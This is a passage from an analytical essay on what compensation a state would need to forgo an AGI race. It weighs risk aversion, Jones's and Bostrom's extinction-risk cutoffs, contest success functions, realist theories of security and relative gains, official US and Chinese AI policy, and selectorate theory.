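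The methods give different answers partly because they measure different things. In the CRRA formula, a single number, gamma, describes dislike of inequality between people, of ups and downs over time, and of risk. Tax schedules give evidence about the first, and saving gives evidence about the second. The price of an AGI gamble depends on the third, which can be fairly weak even in someone who hates an uneven income. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) covers only studies that separate dislike of risk from dislike of ups and downs over time. After correcting for selective reporting, it finds an average gamma of about 1 in general economic research and between 2 and 7 in research on financial markets.

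A gamma between 1 and 2 therefore seems the most reasonable guess for national income, and most official values fall in the lower half of that range. But the price is most sensitive to gamma in this range. Utility has a ceiling only when gamma is above 1, and closing half the gap to that ceiling takes a 5.7-fold rise in consumption at a gamma of 1.4 but only a doubling at 2.

All these estimates also come from incomes people have actually had. An AGI might create goods that nobody can buy today, and these could keep extra income valuable for longer than the curves predict. A commenter on *AGI Cannot Be Predicted from Real Interest Rates* argues that new goods have slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption but not reversed it. That seems right for the last two centuries, when antibiotics and air travel gave rich people new things to buy, but it is weak evidence about a thousandfold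 rise in income.

### Could a government be indifferent to risk?

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government should ignore its citizens' gamma. A government can spread a project's gains and losses over so many taxpayers that each one's share is trivial, and people are close to risk-neutral about trivial sums. If the argument is correct, a state should value the AGI gamble at its average payoff, and the price at which it would give up the gamble could be extremely high.

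For a small gamble, the risk costs each person about

γ × (variance of the person's share) / (2 × consumption)

If n people share a fixed project equally, the variance of each share is 1/n² of the variance of the whole. The total cost of the risk, summed over all n people, is therefore proportional to 1/n.

Suppose a country has 100 million people who each consume 40,000 dollars a year and have a gamma of 2. Its government is considering a project with an even chance of gaining or losing 10 billion dollars. Each person stands to gain or lose 100 dollars, and the risk costs each of them about 25 cents. The total is 25 million dollars, a quarter of one percent of the stake. If the same stake were spread over twice as many people, the total would be half as large. The government can therefore act as if it were risk-neutral when it considers such a project or an ordinary research grant to an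 AI laboratory.

Arrow and Lind state three conditions for this result. The government must pass the gains and losses on to taxpayers in general, each taxpayer's share must become negligible as the number of taxpayers grows, and the project's returns must be unrelated to the rest of national income.

A race for AGI violates all of these conditions. If the same country gambles half its consumption, each person ends up with either 60,000 dollars or 20,000. With a gamma of 2, the certainty equivalent is 30,000 dollars, which is 10,000 below the average. The risk now costs half the stake, and a larger population doesn't reduce that share, because the stake grows with the country. The returns are also closely tied to the rest of national income, since a successful AGI would change wages, pensions and tax revenue together. Much of the gain and loss would fall directly on the owners of AI companies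 and the workers those companies replace, rather than on the treasury. Arrow and Lind accept that risks which fall on particular people should count against a project.

The argument also fails for catastrophe, because citizens can't divide the risk among themselves. A 10 percent chance of extinction gives each citizen a 10 percent chance of death, whether the country has a million people or a billion. The economist Anthony Fisher raised a similar objection in 1973 about environmental damage, which harms everyone exposed to it at the same time.

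Arrow and Lind's idea still partly applies at the international level. Countries could pool the risk over who wins the race by sharing the prize, as in Tan's proposal, but pooling does not reduce the chance that nobody survives.

### What a year of life is worth

Weighing consumption against extinction requires knowing how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones infers this from what Americans pay for safety. The usual US estimate of the value of a life is about $10 million. A 40-year-old has roughly 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

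In the model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, with death at zero, and u′(c) is what one more unit of consumption adds. If today's consumption is 1, v(1) equals 6 for every gamma only if the utility of a year at today's standard of living is also 6. The ceiling ū then has to be

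ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1)

At a gamma of 2 the ceiling is 7, and at 3 it is 6.5.

At a gamma of 2, a year of life today already gives an American 6 of the 7 units of utility that unlimited wealth could provide. Unlimited wealth would therefore add only one unit, while extinction would take away all 6. Society should refuse the gamble when the risk of extinction is above one in seven, even if the economy would otherwise never grow again.

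Jones's fuller model lets the economy grow without AI, which lowers the acceptable risk further. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, there is a one-off chance that everyone dies immediately, and if they don't, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, on top of the death rate. The cutoff is the extinction risk at which society is indifferent between having AI and going without it.

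At a gamma of 2, and in utility per person, the future without AI is worth 325. With 10 percent growth it is worth 341.7, and with infinite consumption 350. The cutoffs follow by division:

1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

1 − 325/350 = 7.1%

The second cutoff is half of one in seven because, after discounting, ordinary growth would close half of the gap to the ceiling anyway.

Jones gives cutoffs for gammas of 1.01 (close to a logarithm), 2 and 3. Most governments' values lie between 1.01 and 2, so the table adds his formula's results for those values, with everything else unchanged.

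| Gamma | Origin of the value | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Jones | 35.0% | 93.4% |
| 1.3 | Green Book, rich and poor households | 15.4% | 27.5% |
| 1.4 | Circular A-4, 2023 revision | 12.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | Jones | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | Jones | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At a gamma of 1 or below, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, so he prefers gammas above 1. Someone who thinks the evidence points to a gamma of 1 could object that he is choosing gamma to avoid a conclusion he dislikes. But the implication that society should accept near-certain extinction is also a reason to doubt that utility stays logarithmic at such extreme wealth.

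In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones says that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity", meaning infinite growth. This slightly overstates his own figures, in which 10 percent growth delivers two-thirds of the gain from infinite consumption when gamma is 2. He also says in the article that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

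### From cutoffs to a price

The same model can give a certainty equivalent for a gamble in which AI brings growth of 10 percent a year with a 10 percent chance of extinction. This is the immediate and permanent change in consumption that, with ordinary growth afterwards, would be exactly as good as the gamble.

| Gamma | Equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times as much |
| 1.4 | 32% more |
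| 2 | 41% less |

If gamma is 1, no treaty partner could pay a state enough to give up the gamble. If it is 1.4, the price is high, though perhaps not absurd for a group of rich countries compensating a smaller one. If it is 2, society would give up as much as 41 percent of its consumption to avoid the gamble, so it would need no compensation.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a related calculation directly from the value of life. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. By comparison, he notes, the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid-19.

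These calculations assume a society that decides for everyone and has no rival, so they leave out what a state might lose by stopping alone. Jones also points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and counting it that way would lower the cutoffs.

Poorer countries should want more income relative to what they have, because they have more room to gain from it and because a year of life at a lower standard of living is worth fewer years of consumption. If a country consumes half as much per person as the United States and otherwise has the same utility function, its risk cutoffs at a gamma of 2 are 10 percent for fast growth and 14.3 percent for infinite consumption, about double the US cutoffs. A poorer rival would therefore tolerate more danger for the same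 growth, even if its government cared just as much about its people's survival.

### Longer life does not run into the ceiling

The low cutoffs depend on AI making people richer without making them live longer. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In that case, the cutoffs for gammas of 2 and 3 rise sharply.

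| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra consumption makes each year only a little better, up to the ceiling, while each extra year of life brings the full utility of being alive. Jones describes extra years as "in the same units" as extinction, because both affect how long people live. At a gamma of 2, halving the death rate would justify a 25.8 percent risk even if the economy grew no faster. Fast growth adds only about three percentage points to that.

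How much this matters depends on how far ahead a society looks. When Jones lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost as much as the present, the cutoff for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a gamma of 2, because extinction destroys more that society values. With the lower death rate included, the cutoff rises to 91 percent, partly because longer lives in this model also mean a permanently larger population. Jones also gives a simpler example in which the effect doesn't depend on permanent population growth. If the number of births is fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time and justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

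At a gamma of 2, infinite consumption with today's death rate is worth 350, while fast growth with half the deaths is worth 458. If the chance of extinction is below about 24 percent, the gamble is worth more than 350, and no amount of money can compensate a state for giving it up. This is the model's most awkward result for compensation. The ceiling on the value of consumption is supposed to keep the price finite, but here it rules out payment in consumption.

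### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer life the centre of the argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates that they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, as opposed to never, raises their life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

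(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom recognises that most people don't value the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. He notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore applies the CRRA formula to life-years, after adjusting them for quality and discounting later ones. He takes three values of gamma (0.15, 0.26 and 0.35) from health economists' estimates. These values apply to length of life, so they don't contradict the higher ones for income.

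The curvature makes little difference to how much risk is acceptable. Suppose life is twice as good after superintelligence and the discount rate is 3 percent a year. By Bostrom's formulas, society should then prefer launching now to never launching if the risk is below 72 percent with no curvature (a gamma of 0), 61 percent with a gamma of 0.26 and 56 percent with 0.35. Discounting limits the value of a longer life in all three cases. The utility function sets no ceiling because each gamma is below 1, but at 3 percent a year even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years.

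Such low gammas probably don't describe how people would choose when their own lives are at stake. With a gamma of 0.26 and no discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept a gamble with even odds of immediate death or 102 more years of life. Probably few people would take that bet.

 Health economists' estimates come largely from questions about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has evidence about choices between death and centuries of life.

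Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their cutoffs of 29 percent and 97 percent imply. With fast growth and a gamma of 2, using Bostrom's death rate in Jones's formula raises the cutoff from 29 to about 50 percent. Much of the remaining difference comes from whom they count. Bostrom considers only people alive now, while Jones's planner also counts people not yet born, who lose everything in an extinction.

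A state could also delay superintelligence instead of giving it up forever, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, with a gamma of 0.35 and safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best choice is to launch at once if the initial risk is 5 percent, wait 1.9 years if it is 20 percent, and wait nine years if it is 50 percent. A government that shared these assumptions might need no payment for a joint pause of that length, but it would want a great deal for a permanent ban. Bostrom worries that a pause could become a permanent ban, and a government with the same worry would ask for more even if the treaty had an end date.

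### The replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for counting only existing people. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation does not reflect that. He also thinks Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a measure of their well-being. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, because he thinks at the very least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

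Readers made similar points in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people as the whole of ethics, but that it may be one part of a more complex view. Another reader defended this focus as a fair description of what most people care about, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly.

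The critics have the stronger ethical argument, since a calculation that leaves out future people can't settle whether to risk their never existing. But the price at which a state would give up the gamble depends on what its government values, and governments answer to living voters. Bostrom's focus on living people may therefore describe governments' incentives fairly well. Falling birth rates are poor evidence for it, though, because people have fewer children for many reasons, including the cost of housing. Haggstrom is also only guessing about what most people would say. If he is right, a democratic government would put far less weight on the prospect of very long lives than Bostrom's model does, and its price would be closer to the one for consumption alone.

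If governments want AGI in order to lengthen lives, medical advances could meet that aim in a way extra money can't. Bostrom thinks an effective anti-ageing therapy could come from ordinary research or from AI systems short of full AGI, and that it would considerably delay the best time to launch AGI. In his example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer AGI would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. A treaty that paid for medical research and shared the results would also make a state better off under the agreement, so it would need less compensation. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, which is a problem because governments would have to sign the treaty well before then.

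## Security: the ceiling on survival and the pull of relative position

Security is the clearest case of an objective with a ceiling, because a country's chance of survival can't exceed 100 percent, while its income can keep growing. A state that is already near the ceiling therefore has little security to gain from winning a race for AGI. If it has a 98 percent chance of surviving the next few decades as an independent country, a victory that made it perfectly safe would add only two percentage points, while a rival's victory could take away as many as 98.

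### What a safe state can win and lose

Suppose a state has even odds of winning the race, and the winner is sure to survive while the loser has a 50 percent chance. Racing then gives the state a 75 percent chance of survival, compared with 98 percent under mutual restraint. It would need a 96 percent chance of winning for the race to match the agreement. Even a state that was certain to win should refuse if the race carried more than a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe that spares nobody, because its chance of survival would then be below 98 percent.

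If stopping alone cuts the state's chance of winning from a half to a quarter, its chance of survival falls from 75 to 62.5 percent, and to agree to stop it would need something that makes up for those 12.5 points. Winning instead of losing raises this state's chance of survival by 50 points, but 48 of them only preserve the safety it has now. So 12 of the 12.5 points are safety it already has and fears losing, and the other half point is safety it hopes to gain.

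The price therefore depends mostly on how dangerous losing is. In the table, the odds stay the same and only the loser's chance of survival changes.

| Loser's chance of survival | Points lost by stopping alone | Points lost by racing instead of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 23 |
| 0% | 25 | 48 |

None of this requires concave utility. A government that cares only about survival values every percentage point of survival probability equally, so it is risk-neutral about that probability. The asymmetry comes entirely from the state's initial chance of survival. A state that starts at 50 percent has as much to gain as to lose, so it would find the same gamble far more tempting.

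The length of the period also matters. A state with a 98 percent chance of surviving each year has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years, so a victory that permanently ended the danger would raise that chance by 64 percentage points. No foreign power has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state, so a yearly risk of 2 percent is probably much too high for the United States or China, though an advocate of racing could argue that they do face such a risk because decades of dangerous rivalry lie ahead.

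Governments may also treat losses differently from gains. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, assumes that states generally avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. Suppose a government that is used to 98 percent safety must choose between a sure 75 percent and an even chance of 98 or 50. The gamble averages 74, but the government might take it anyway because it offers a chance of losing nothing. If so, a state that believed it was falling behind would ask for more to give up an AGI gamble than a comparison of averages implies.

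### How much security arms can buy

A chance of survival has a ceiling, but the means of surviving, such as weapons, soldiers and now computing power, have none. Economists connect the two with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. In the version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traces to the economist Gordon Tullock, the chance is

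p = own^m / (own^m + rival^m)

where m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. When m is 1, a state's chance of winning is simply its own strength divided by the total. The table shows what this implies against a weak rival and a strong one.

| Own arms | Chance of winning, rival has 100 | Gain from 100 more | Chance of winning, rival has 400 | Gain from 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
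| 100 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 20.0% | 13.3 |
| 200 | 66.7% | 8.3 | 33.3% | 9.5 |
| 300 | 75.0% | 5.0 | 42.9% | 7.1 |
| 400 | 80.0% | 3.3 | 50.0% | 5.6 |
| 800 | 88.9% | 1.1 | 66.7% | 2.6 |

At a given level of rival arms, each extra hundred adds less security than the last. A state with 400 against a rival's 100 might reasonably think it had enough. If the rival then builds up to 400, the state's chance of winning falls from 80 to 50 percent, and the value of another hundred rises from 3.3 points to 5.6. (The rival's build-up has this effect only until it catches up. Once it is well ahead, further growth makes the state's extra arms less useful again.)

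To turn this into a chance of survival, suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the rival attacks, and that losing the war means losing independence. If each side has 100 units of arms, the state is 98 percent safe. Raising its own arms to 400 units makes it 99.2 percent safe. If the rival then does the same, the state is back at 98 percent, and both sides have paid for 300 extra units without becoming any safer.

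In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) models how large this waste can be. Two countries divide their resources between guns and butter, and whoever wins the contest gets all the butter. If the countries are identical and m is 1, his equations imply that each spends half its resources on guns, although the guns cancel out. If m is 2, each spends two-thirds. A reliable ban on guns would double both countries' consumption in the first case and triple it in the second, so neither would need payment to join. Skaperdas also finds that a country that is better at making butter tends to make fewer guns, because it gives up more butter for each gun, and can end up weaker. He warns against taking this literally, and it would be an unsafe guide to AGI because AGI could make a country better at producing both.

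A more decisive technology raises the value of a small lead. A state with twice its rival's strength wins 67 percent of the time when m is 1 and 89 percent when m is 3. If AGI made war more decisive, a leader would therefore reach the ceiling sooner, but a state that fell slightly behind would lose more.

Hirshleifer also proposed a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio:

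p = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (rival − own)))

If k is 0.04 and the rival has 100 units of arms, a state with no arms wins 2 percent of the time, a state with 50 units wins 12 percent, and a state with 100 wins half the time. A state with 150 wins 88 percent, and one with 200 wins 98 percent. Extra arms bring increasing returns until the state draws level with its rival, and diminishing returns after that. Hirshleifer thinks this fits military experience, because moving from slightly weaker to slightly stronger than the enemy makes an enormous difference. If AGI works the same way, diminishing returns apply only to the leader, and two evenly matched states would each demand a great deal in return for stopping alone.

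The two versions also have different implications for disarmament. When the ratio matters, two unarmed states can't stay unarmed without enforcement, because the smallest force would raise its owner's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. When the difference matters, the first unit of arms adds only about one percentage point with k at 0.04. If that unit costs 1, it isn't worth buying for a prize worth 100 or less, so mutual disarmament can hold without enforcement, but it breaks down if the prize is worth 400. A ceiling on the value of the prize therefore helps preserve this peace, even if the prize itself grows without limit. Hirshleifer adds a case in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it less does best to give up without a fight and keep its 7 percent chance.

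Nobody knows which formula, or which value of m, would describe a contest between states with AGI. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, note that researchers have rarely estimated these formulas even for ordinary war. The best data they describe cover battles between 1600 and 1989, most of which lasted a day or less. They also show how to give a defender an advantage. If a defender's arms count three times as much as an attacker's, the defender wins 75 percent of the time with equal forces, rather than 50 percent.

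### Why a small arsenal can be enough

Nuclear weapons are the best real example of security levelling off. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined major power unless it had a powerful ally. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't enabled it to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

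Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A contest success function based on strength alone would therefore overstate what a nuclear-armed state loses when its rival pulls ahead. In the earlier table, Fearon's view corresponds to a chance of survival near 96 percent for the loser, where the price of stopping alone is small.

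Fearon allows some exceptions. An early lead in AGI could help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could disable American forces early. A government that counts its allies' safety as part of its own security is much further from the ceiling than one that counts only its own survival, and would want more in return for stopping. Fearon also expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological weapons or spread propaganda. Winning the race would not necessarily protect the winner from them, so it may not deliver even the last two points.

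Arms buildups can also level off without nuclear weapons. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models two states that can each build one unit of arms per period and attack at any time. An attacker wins if it has at least r times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is valuable enough to justify the cost of arms, both states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. That level is the smallest whole number above 1/(r − 1).

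| Superiority an attacker needs (r) | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | no limit |

In a fuller version of the model, states keep building for longer if they are greedier for territory, if war would do them less damage, or if it is harder to notice that a rival has started building again. AGI progress is hard to notice because much of it happens in software inside guarded buildings. If a state could get several steps ahead before anyone noticed, each side would want a larger margin of safety. Inspections would reduce that margin, so states would need less in return for restraint.

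In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) finds that arms races can also be self-reinforcing. When a state spends money on deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it and attack relatively more attractive, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. Compensation could reverse the process, because a payment that makes peace more valuable to one state also makes that state less dangerous to the rival that paid.

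### Whether states ever have enough power

Realist scholars of international relations start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, but they disagree about whether states ever stop wanting power. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states want survival first and treat power as a means to it. A state that becomes too strong frightens others into joining forces against it, so a sensible state seeks only an appropriate amount of power. Scholars call this position defensive realism.

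John Mearsheimer reached the opposite conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that a state can't know what its rivals intend, or how much power it will need in ten or twenty years, so it should take every good opportunity to gain more until it is the hegemon, the state that dominates all the others. He thought oceans put global hegemony out of reach, so great powers settle for dominating their own region and stopping rivals from dominating theirs. He made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority. AGI matters to his theory because some people expect it to provide such an advantage.

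Waltz and Mearsheimer both say that states ultimately want to survive, so in both theories a state's utility has a ceiling. They disagree about how much power a state needs to get near it. Even Mearsheimer's argument does not imply an unlimited price for giving up the gamble, because hegemony can't be worth more than the safety it adds. If a state is already 98 percent safe, hegemony can add at most two percentage points of safety, so a race with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe is a bad way to pursue it. His theory does imply a high price for stopping alone, since a rival that won the race would become the hegemon.

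Lieshout's position is close to Waltz's. He applies the economists' law of diminishing marginal utility to the means of security to explain why states don't put all their effort into acquiring them. He assumes the law holds here rather than showing that it does, but government defence spending offers a way to test it.

Other realists think Waltz and Mearsheimer are wrong to give all states the same motive. Charles Glaser distinguishes security seekers, which want to keep what they have, from greedy states, which value expansion even when they don't need it for safety. Randall Schweller similarly distinguishes states that accept the existing order from revisionist states that want to change it, and he criticises realists for assuming that all states are in the first group.

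The distinction has a large effect on the price. Suppose a revisionist government values a territory as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in its chance of survival, and can take it only by winning the race. If the loser has a 50 percent chance of survival, the revisionist would race once it was 60 percent sure of winning, whereas a security seeker would have to be 96 percent sure. If the revisionist was certain to win, it would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 25 percent. Its utility still has a ceiling, because it wants one particular territory, but it starts much further below that ceiling than a security seeker does. A government that wanted expansion for its own sake might have no ceiling.

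Glaser and Schweller's approach seems the most useful for estimating what a state would accept to give up an AGI gamble, because it treats a government's motives as something to find out. But motives are hard to observe from outside, and even a security seeker can look aggressive. In Fearon's 2011 model, when a security seeker faces a greedy state, the security seeker builds more arms on average. It needs them for protection, while the greedy state has a use for a large army only if it expects to gain something with it.

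### When a state cares about its rank

A government might also care how its wealth and power compare with those of other states. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this concern often prevents cooperation. A state that can't count on anyone's protection must worry that a partner will turn today's larger gain into tomorrow's military advantage. It may therefore refuse a deal that benefits both, if the partner would benefit more. Grieco wrote the state's utility as

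U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is the partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap.

Lieshout tests the formula with a deal that gives a state 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and it accepts the deal, but if k is 1, its utility is −10 and it refuses. Lieshout objects that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state might hate to see an ally gain more from an alliance, but would still join if the alternative was destruction by a common enemy. The objection applies to AGI, because a state should compare the gap under a treaty with the gap it would risk by racing.

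With raw income as the payoff, Grieco's formula has no ceiling, since each extra dollar always counts the same. The result changes if both payoffs first go through a utility function that has a ceiling. For two identical states, the difference between winning and losing is then

(1 + 2k) × (u(A) − u(B))

where A is the winner's income and B is the loser's. The ceiling survives, so utility in absolute wealth still saturates. But concern for rank multiplies the stakes by 1 + 2k, because winning puts the state ahead and losing puts it behind.

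A state with strongly diminishing returns to wealth can still be in a prisoner's dilemma if it cares enough about falling behind. In the race model from RAND, racing was never dominant for a country with a gamma of 2, because the most it could gain by accelerating was 0.125 and the shared cost was 0.25. If that country also has a k of 1, the most it can gain rises to 0.375, and racing is dominant for any prize above six times its present income. Any k above one half has this effect if the prize is large enough.

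A government might instead care about its share of the two countries' combined wealth. A share can't exceed 1, so it has a ceiling too, but a state gets no closer to it by growing richer if its rival grows just as fast. Suppose two states each have an income of 100. To raise one state's share from a half to two-thirds, an outside country would have to double that state's income. The rival could achieve the same result by handing over a third of its own income, but its own share would fall by as much as the other's rose. If both states care only about their shares, no transfer between them can leave both better off, so an agreement has to offer them something else, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

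Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If two states each have an income of 100 and a deal gives the first 10 and the second 15, the first state's share of their total income falls from 50 to 48.9 percent. If a third state with an income of 100 is left out of the deal, the first state's share of the total rises from 33.3 to 33.8 percent, because it gains more on the outsider than it loses to its partner. Grieco disputed Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal replied with a further proof. Snidal's result gives limited reason for optimism about AGI as long as the United States and China see each other as the only rival that matters.

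Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states care about rank because of the constraints they face, not because they value it for its own sake. In his model, states want only absolute wealth, but a state that falls behind may have to fight a stronger opponent. A state therefore acts as if it cared about relative gains when the cost of war is low enough to make fighting a real option, and pursues only its own gains when war is too costly to be worth starting.

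The difference affects the price. If Grieco is right that k is part of what a state wants, a buyer can only compensate the state for it. If Powell is right, anything that makes conquest harder also reduces k, and secure nuclear forces should already keep it low between the United States and China. Powell's explanation seems more plausible for gains that a rival could turn into weapons than for prestige, which governments pursue even when there is no danger of war.

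*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that the whole contrast is misleading. A dispute is always over how to divide something, and any later benefits come from settling it. In 1993 India and China agreed to respect the existing line on their disputed border. That was a relative loss for India, which wanted more than the line gave it, regardless of any goodwill that followed. A freeze on AI development would similarly let whichever state was ahead keep its lead. The state behind would give up its chance of overtaking and might want compensation for that alone.

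### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Official American texts use the language of dominance. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that his administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls winning "imperative" for the United States and its allies.

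This does not show that the United States wants unlimited power. The executive order presents AI dominance as a way to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and at least the last of these has a ceiling. Much of the Action Plan concerns data centres, exports and technical standards, where dominance is closer to market share than to control over other countries. The administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 rejects global domination as an American goal and promises to prevent other countries from achieving it, as we would expect from a state that mainly feared losing.

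Chinese official statements seem closer to seeking sufficiency, at least when they address foreigners. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. His government published an action plan for global AI governance at the same time. At home, however, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must become self-reliant in AI, and in October the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications. An older government plan, from 2017, aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Unlike self-reliance, which a country can achieve without leading, that goal requires staying ahead of everyone else.

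Both governments have reasons to choose these words, whatever their actual goals are. American officials need money from Congress and support from companies, and the threat of losing a race helps them get both. China is behind in advanced chips, so it would benefit from rules that spread the technology and lose from rules that preserve the American lead. A government gives up very little by talking this way, and a security seeker and a greedy state could sign the same document.

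The texts tell us more about what a government would want in return for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a finish line, which a decisive strategic advantage would provide, and that there is no such thing as a race for GDP. The American documents describe a race but never define the point at which the United States would have won. They express a wish to stay ahead, and the amount of AI needed for that depends on what China has. A government with that aim would demand a great deal in return for stopping while China continued. If China stopped too, that government could keep its lead without building anything more, and the obstacle would be what China would demand for accepting second place.

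## Rulers: staying in office, and aims without a limit

A country's leaders decide whether it races to build AGI, and they don't stand to gain or lose the same things as the country. A president who thinks AGI might cause a catastrophe in ten years may still worry more about an election in two years. What it would take for the country to hold back therefore depends partly on who can remove its leader, and on what the leader wants besides staying in office.

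### Whom a ruler has to satisfy

Selectorate theory explains policy by what leaders must do to keep power. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that all leaders want to stay in office, because they can achieve little without it. They describe every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs. It may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen generals in a dictatorship.

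Leaders can reward their coalition with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to supporters. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If the coalition has 10 members, the leader can give each member $100 instead, and they prefer the money. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good.

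National security is a public good in this sense, and so are most things that make a whole country richer. A leader with a large coalition therefore has reason to want roughly what the country wants. A leader with a small coalition cares about national income mainly as a source of revenue, and about national security mainly when a foreign power might overthrow the regime.

How much revenue such a leader can keep depends on the coalition's alternatives. As one speaker explains in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the leader has to pay supporters just enough that they wouldn't do better by defecting to a rival. The rival can promise them everything this year, but may drop them later. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a defector's chance of a place in the rival's later coalitions is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of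 the selectorate. If the leader hands out only private goods, and supporters value these in proportion to their amount, the share of revenue the leader has to pay out works out as

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S)

where δ is the value of a payment next year relative to one this year. With δ at 0.9, the leader pays out 10 percent of revenue if the coalition is a hundredth of the selectorate and 18 percent if it is half. (Democratic leaders don't pocket the other 82 percent, because with a large coalition they have to spend most of the money on public goods.)

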